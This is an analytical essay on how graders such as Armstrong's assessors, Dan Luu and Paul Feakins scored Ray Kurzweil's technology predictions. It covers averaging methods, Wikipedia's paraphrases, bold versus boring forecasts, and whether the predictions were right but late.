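Luu is right about what the 12% measures, but the 3% is also a problem, because averaging pulls scores towards the middle of the scale. A statement rounds to "true" only if almost everyone rates it at or near "true". Averaging also reduces Kurzweil's clear failures. About 50% of all ratings were "false", but by Luu's count only 32 statements, or 30% of the list, have a mean that rounds to "false" (4.5 or more). Luu says that the median or the most common rating could also be defended, and either would be less sensitive to a few dissenters.

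Luu's second complaint is that assessors could skip statements, which might distort the pooled total if, for example, people avoided the hard ones. Selective skipping is unlikely to have distorted the 2019 result. Of the 34 assessors, 24 rated all 105 statements, and Armstrong reports that dropping the four who left gaps in their lists changed nothing to two significant figures. But even if all 34 had rated every statement, the 12% figure would only give the chance that a randomly chosen assessor called a randomly chosen statement true, not the share of predictions that were true.

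There is much less data for 2009. The nine direct volunteers produced about three ratings per statement, and Luu points out that most of them covered less than half the list. Luu also criticizes the arbitrary way they picked statements, but this goes too far, because *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* records only three departures from the random orders, all apparently accidental. Random selection protects the overall percentage from bias, but three ratings are too few to judge any one statement with much confidence. The Youtopia volunteers did choose their own statements, so the criticism fits them better.

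Luu also asks why anyone should trust votes that come largely from Less Wrong readers, since popular comments on such forums are often plainly wrong. Luu contrasts this with Arb Research, a firm that graded old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, reviewed its graders' answers and paid people who found mistakes. Armstrong had no such check. Adding more volunteers from the same forum wouldn't correct errors caused by gaps in knowledge that they all shared.

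It's hard to say which way the assessors' errors would run. People who join a futurology board might be inclined to favor Kurzweil. But one commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that assessors might mark true predictions as false because they didn't know about recent or obscure technology. The commenter proposed checking whether seeing Kurzweil's evidence changed their ratings. This could have helped the prediction about eyeglass displays, since few people had seen the army's, but it probably wouldn't have helped the one about dictation.

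### Is Kurzweil right but late?

Some readers of the 2020 results suggested that Kurzweil's predictions are right except for their dates. If he is always about ten years early, most of the 2019 predictions should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true by 2039. One reader gave the first possibility a 15% chance and the second 25%, which leaves 60% for neither. Armstrong expected a mix of right, premature and wrong predictions rather than any consistent pattern.

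Armstrong also noticed that many of the predictions would stay true once they came true. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise over time even if he had no special insight, since a list of plausible inventions with random dates would improve too. The predictions would support "right but late" only if they came true after similar delays. Four of the 2019 predictions, now seven years overdue, give a rough idea of whether they do.

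**Driverless cars.** Kurzweil wrote that automated driving would be highly reliable and installed in nearly all roads, that people would no longer be allowed to drive on highways, and that there would be very few accidents. His prediction about reliability now looks good in some American cities. By March 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, double the figure of a year earlier (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By September its public service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show that it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides that month in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company was aiming for more than a million rides a week nationally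 by the end of the year (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's own safety analysis covers 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had in the same cities. But Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total is less than 0.01% of a single year's traffic.

Kurzweil's prediction about highways hasn't come true either. He expected people to stop driving there first and keep driving on local roads, with an automated system always ready to take control. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it hadn't yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways. Nobody has banned human drivers from highways. One part of the prediction came true late and in limited areas, but the parts about all roads, highways and accidents remain false.

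Kurzweil wrote that people would be "beginning to have relationships" with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. By 2025 this was clearly true of companions and lovers. Chatbot apps such as Replika and Character.AI had millions of users, some of whom described a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. The prediction may even have been right for 2019, because Replika was already available then and Kurzweil said only that such relationships would be "beginning".

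Kurzweil expected three-dimensional lattices of nanotubes to be a common form of computing circuitry. In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that nanotube chips were not even on the horizon, and in 2026 the processors in ordinary phones, laptops and data centres still use silicon transistors. Although this is only one of 105 predictions, its failure matters to Kurzweil's theory because he had named nanotubes as a likely successor to silicon when silicon's S-curve leveled off.

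Kurzweil predicted a life expectancy of over one hundred by 2019. In the United States, it was about 79 years in 2019 and is about 79 now. If it rose by 0.2 years per year, the rate Luu gives for the period when Kurzweil was writing, it would take about another century to reach one hundred. That is far longer than a ten-year delay or a doubling of the timescale would allow.

No single delay fits all four predictions. The same commenter thought that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software, citing speech recognition, live captions and translation apps as examples that had come true only in the few years before 2020. The two predictions here that depend on software have come at least partly true, while the other two have made little progress. This fits the commenter's pattern, but four hand-picked predictions can't establish it.

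## How the Wikipedia list itself was graded, and why the scores differ

Armstrong's assessors rated statements from Kurzweil's own book. Dan Luu's 2022 grading used Wikipedia's list instead.

### The citation behind the grading

Luu took up the list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of the 86% figure. Diamandis described the 147 predictions behind that figure as ones Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's". But all 147 were about 2009, as Kurzweil said in an interview with Fortune (2017), and neither number can be derived from Wikipedia's list.

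Luu seems to have merged two articles. The opening line that Luu quotes is almost the same as that of Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims the singularity will happen by 2045* (2017), which Galeon and Reedy published on 14 March, though they wrote, more carefully, that Kurzweil "claims" an 86 percent accuracy rate. The sentence about the 147 predictions, which Luu attributes to Diamandis, is older and appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Why Ray Kurzweil’s Predictions Are Right 86% of the Time* (2016). That page reposts an article in which 2013 is still in the future, so Diamandis may have been repeating someone else's words. The copy of the list that Luu graded therefore probably dates from March 2017, though it could be older if the link was in a separate piece by Diamandis.

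People kept using the figure after Luu's grading. Diamandis put it in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, which he wrote after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

### Four hits out of 59

Luu rated 59 entries and counted four as true, or 7%. A looser count that includes a few borderline entries gives seven out of 62, or 11%.

Luu's copy of the list has 67 bullets, so the main score leaves out about eight. Luu called some of them undefined, including the $1,000 computer that performs a trillion calculations per second. Luu wrote that this entry was "technically true", but that peak speed is a silly way to measure a computer unless someone defines the calculation. Luu marked others unknown, such as prototype personal flying vehicles, and didn't look them up because the overall accuracy was so low. That's a poor reason to skip an entry, but even if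 all eight were true, the score would be only 12 out of 67, or 18%.

The low score is due much more to Luu's strict reading, which counts a prediction as true only if every part is true as written on its date. One prediction for 2009 is that people use personal computers "the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books". Luu accepted only the book size, and marked the whole prediction false because the sizes are joined by "and" rather than "or".

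The same rule decided a prediction for 2019 that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use. By 2019 neural nets recognised speech and faces on ordinary phones, but genetic algorithms, which improve a design by repeatedly varying it and keeping the best versions, were still a specialist tool. Luu was logically right to mark the entry false. But someone who had read it in 1999 and invested in neural nets would have done very well, and Armstrong had told his assessors to consider whether someone who believed a prediction could have profited from it.

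Luu didn't always apply the strict reading consistently. Luu marked as true the entry that translating machines are of much higher quality in 2019 and "are routinely used in conversations", but explained only the quality, although routine use is the harder part. Luu also accepted the entry about talking to computers while calling it a "no" in spirit, then cited the spirit of the prediction as a reason to reject one about wearable computers that monitor the body. These choices don't all count against Kurzweil, but they matter because there were only four hits and changing one verdict moves the score by almost two points.

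### What the paraphrases changed

Luu graded the entries as Wikipedia's editors had worded them, and the editors had sometimes changed the prediction. The worst case is "The basic needs of the underclass are met", for 2019, which Luu marked false, noting that it wasn't true even in the United States. In the book, Kurzweil writes that the underclass "continues as an issue", and that society is rich enough to provide food and housing without much strain, but people still argue about responsibility and opportunity. The editors turned his claim that society could meet these needs into a claim that it does. Armstrong's assessors, who had the original wording, gave the first part of Kurzweil's passage the best score of all 105 statements.

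Two other paraphrases also made Kurzweil's predictions harder to satisfy. He wrote that in 2009 people would "routinely" read books, magazines and newspapers on small displays, but the editors wrote that most books would be read on screens. Kurzweil's version is at least arguable, because Amazon's Kindle had been on sale for two years by then, but the editors' version is plainly false. For 2019, he wrote that people were beginning to have relationships with automated personalities, which the editors changed to "deep relationships".

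But the paraphrase of the neural net prediction helped Kurzweil, because "wide use" is a much weaker claim than the one in his book. There he predicted that neural nets and genetic algorithms together would make up the majority of the world's computing in 2019. The original wording would also have changed Luu's argument about "and", since a combined share can reach a majority even if hardly anyone uses genetic algorithms. The prediction would probably still have failed, but because the combined share fell short of a majority.

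The list also changed between versions. In Luu's copy, the voice-activated typewriter was due by 1985, three years after Kurzweil founded a company to build it, but in the June 2018 version the date is 1995. Luu considered speech recognition hopeless for a typewriter even around 2013, so by that standard the entry fails with either date. A more lenient grader could count the slow dictation programs on sale by 1995 as meeting the later date, but not the earlier one.

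The number of entries for 2009 changed much more, from 15 in Luu's copy to 39 in the June 2018 version. Anyone who applied Luu's rules to the later version would be grading a substantially different set of predictions.

### A grading of the 2005 book

Paul Feakins (2017), a web developer, graded the predictions in Kurzweil's 2005 book in a blog post also titled *The Singularity is Near*. He quoted each passage with its page number, which avoided the problem of paraphrase. Feakins had loved the book when he first read it in 2007. He reread it, noted every prediction he could now check, and split the longer passages into separate claims. He counted 9 claims as true (36%) and 16 as false.

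Feakins was a sympathetic grader. He still called himself a "Singularitarian" afterwards and thought 36% "quite impressive", because nearly all the predictions had seemed wildly optimistic when he first read them. He also gave credit for things that arrived late or in a different form. Kurzweil had described an assistant that notices someone struggling to remember an actress and whispers her name without being asked. Feakins marked this true because his phone could answer the question if he asked it. Kurzweil had also predicted convincing virtual reality in the early 2010s, which Feakins took to end in 2015. He marked this true because a good headset cost about £500 in 2017. If those two predictions were not counted as true, his score would be 7 out of 25, or 28%.

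Even so, Feakins thought Kurzweil was too easy on himself. In the 2010 report, Kurzweil had rated his prediction of displays in eyeglasses and contact lenses "essentially correct" because he thought they were likely to become common within a couple of years. Seven years later, Feakins asked where they were. The rating is weak because it depends on a new prediction that Kurzweil didn't check in the report.

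Scores also depend on which book is graded. Feakins thought driverless cars were ahead of schedule because, in his 2005 book, Kurzweil treated them as a long way off and gave no date. But in his 1999 book he had predicted them by 2009, and a grader who reads only the later book would overlook that miss.

Feakins explains the misses by saying that Kurzweil was good at predicting what would be technically possible but bad at predicting what people would want. Kurzweil wrote at length about computers woven into clothing but didn't mention the smartphone. The explanation fits the clothing prediction well, but not the prediction of a drug that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil expected that drug within five to ten years, and plenty of people would have bought it.

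### The same predictions under different graders

Few predictions have published grades from all three of Kurzweil, Armstrong's assessors and Luu. The table shows four of the most useful cases. A dash means the grader didn't cover the prediction or published only an overall score. The assessors' scale runs from 1 (true) to 5 (false).

| Prediction | Kurzweil | Armstrong's assessors | Luu |
|---|---|---|---|
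| Intelligent roads, 2009 | Wrong | One assessor: in use, false; local roads still ordinary, true | False |
| Translating telephones, by 2009 | Essentially correct | – | False |
| Privacy and encryption, 2019 | – | Mean 1.4 | False |
| Cochlear implants widely used, 2019 | – | Mean about 2.5, but most often 1 | True |

The half-credit on intelligent roads comes entirely from splitting.

Lateness matters more for translating telephones. Kurzweil accepted an app that was a few months old, while Luu thought the technology "basically hopeless in 2010". The graders also disagree about how well a product has to work. In 2017, Feakins counted real-time translation as true because it existed, even though his bilingual friends told him it wasn't great. Luu still found machine translation comically bad in 2022.

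The privacy prediction shows how partial credit and paraphrase can combine to make scores differ. Armstrong's assessors graded a statement about only encryption and databases. The entry in Wikipedia's list combines encryption with a claim that public places and workplaces are monitored everywhere and all actions are recorded permanently. Luu replied that this was true of some public spaces in some countries but "untrue as stated". Both verdicts are reasonable given the wording each grader had.

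The prediction about cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a sense of hearing, is unusual because Luu graded it more generously than many of the assessors did. Luu and those assessors probably disagreed about what "widely used" means, since the implants are common among some groups of deaf people but rare in the population as a whole. The prediction about displays in eyeglasses raises the same problem. Kurzweil said the army's use of them was enough. Luu answered that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so if limited use counts, the prediction was true before Kurzweil made it. That's a good objection, but Luu accepted the cochlear implant prediction while saying that the implants, too, were arguably already in wide use in 1999.

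The overall scores roughly show how much these causes matter. The biggest drop is from Kurzweil's 86% for 2009 to the 42% from Armstrong's direct volunteers. The predictions were split differently, the definitions were stricter, and Kurzweil was marking his own work, but nobody has separated the effects of the three. For 2019 the assessors' figure falls to 24%, or 12% without the "weakly true" ratings.

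Luu's 7% is far below Kurzweil's 86% but not far below the assessors' 12% for the 2019 predictions. Counting each of the assessors' 105 statements by its most common rating gives a similar result, with 14 rated true, or 13%. Kurzweil's 86% covers only predictions for 2009, while 41 of the 67 entries in Luu's copy are about 2019 and only 15 are about 2009. Luu also gave no partial credit.

### Were the correct predictions easy?

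A score of 7% on very bold predictions could be more impressive than 42% on mostly obvious ones. Armstrong's impression was that even 30% beat chance, but Luu thinks the correct predictions on Wikipedia's list were mostly "very boring". One was that the world economy would keep growing. Another was about cochlear implants, whose use had been rising slowly and steadily, so it would come true unless something drastic happened.

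Luu uses this to answer people who say bold forecasters deserve some leeway. Suppose one person makes 40 boring predictions and gets seven right. Another makes the same 40 with the same result, and adds 22 wild ones that all fail. Luu sees no reason to give the second person extra credit for boldness. Luu is right on this point, because failed wild predictions don't make the boring successes more impressive.

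Luu's grading method favours boring hits. A bold prediction usually has several parts, and under the strict reading it fails if any one of them does, whereas "there has not been a global economic collapse" has little in it that can fail. The neural net entry, one of the more interesting predictions on the list, failed because of the part about genetic algorithms. Luu acknowledges that the graded entries don't include Kurzweil's successful chess forecast from 1990, and points out that the list omits some bad misses, including a prediction that life expectancy would be over one hundred by 2019.

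Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more generous in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He used Armstrong's two assessments and put Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", "too aggressive overall, but with some notable hits". Luu accuses him of rounding up, partly for counting "weakly true" ratings in Kurzweil's favor, since under Luu's rule anything less than "true" is false as written. But Karnofsky was asking whether futurists tend to be roughly right, and for that question it would be odd to treat a near miss like a complete failure.

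Karnofsky admits that there is no clear quantitative benchmark for a good score. His partial solution comes from a study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein that he commissioned from Arb Research. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on), with 3 meaning speculative but on trend.

The ratings make a large difference for Heinlein. With ambiguous cases and near misses left out, he got 32% of all his predictions right, against Asimov's 44%. On the predictions rated 4 or 5, Heinlein got one out of 17 right and Asimov got 10 out of 21. A similar breakdown for Kurzweil would be more useful than another overall percentage.

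It wouldn't settle the matter, though. Asimov and Clarke both did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on all their predictions together, and a good measure of difficulty should usually show the opposite. The numbers are small, so this may be luck. But the scorers also had to guess decades later what had once seemed obvious, which is hard to do without being influenced by what happened.

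Kurzweil's predictions are especially hard to compare with chance. A random guess at a future computer speed would have a tiny chance of being right, while the chance that poverty would still be an issue in 2019 was close to 100%. The average chance of success across the list therefore depends on how many predictions of each kind it contains. Kurzweil didn't attach probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can check whether the ones he was surest of came true more often. A better baseline would be what other informed people in 1999 expected for the same subjects and dates, but none of these graders collected those expectations.

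The closest substitute is Luu's grading of other futurists, which was also strict. Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) scored 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku, who had called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", scored 3% on the part of *Visions* (1997) that Luu read. Kurzweil's 7% is therefore normal for a futurist of the late 1990s, at least by Luu's rules. The programmer Steve Yegge did much better, scoring 4.5 out of 9 on predictions he made in 2004. But he was writing about his own field, mostly five to ten years ahead, and Luu chose him because he already had a reputation for being right.
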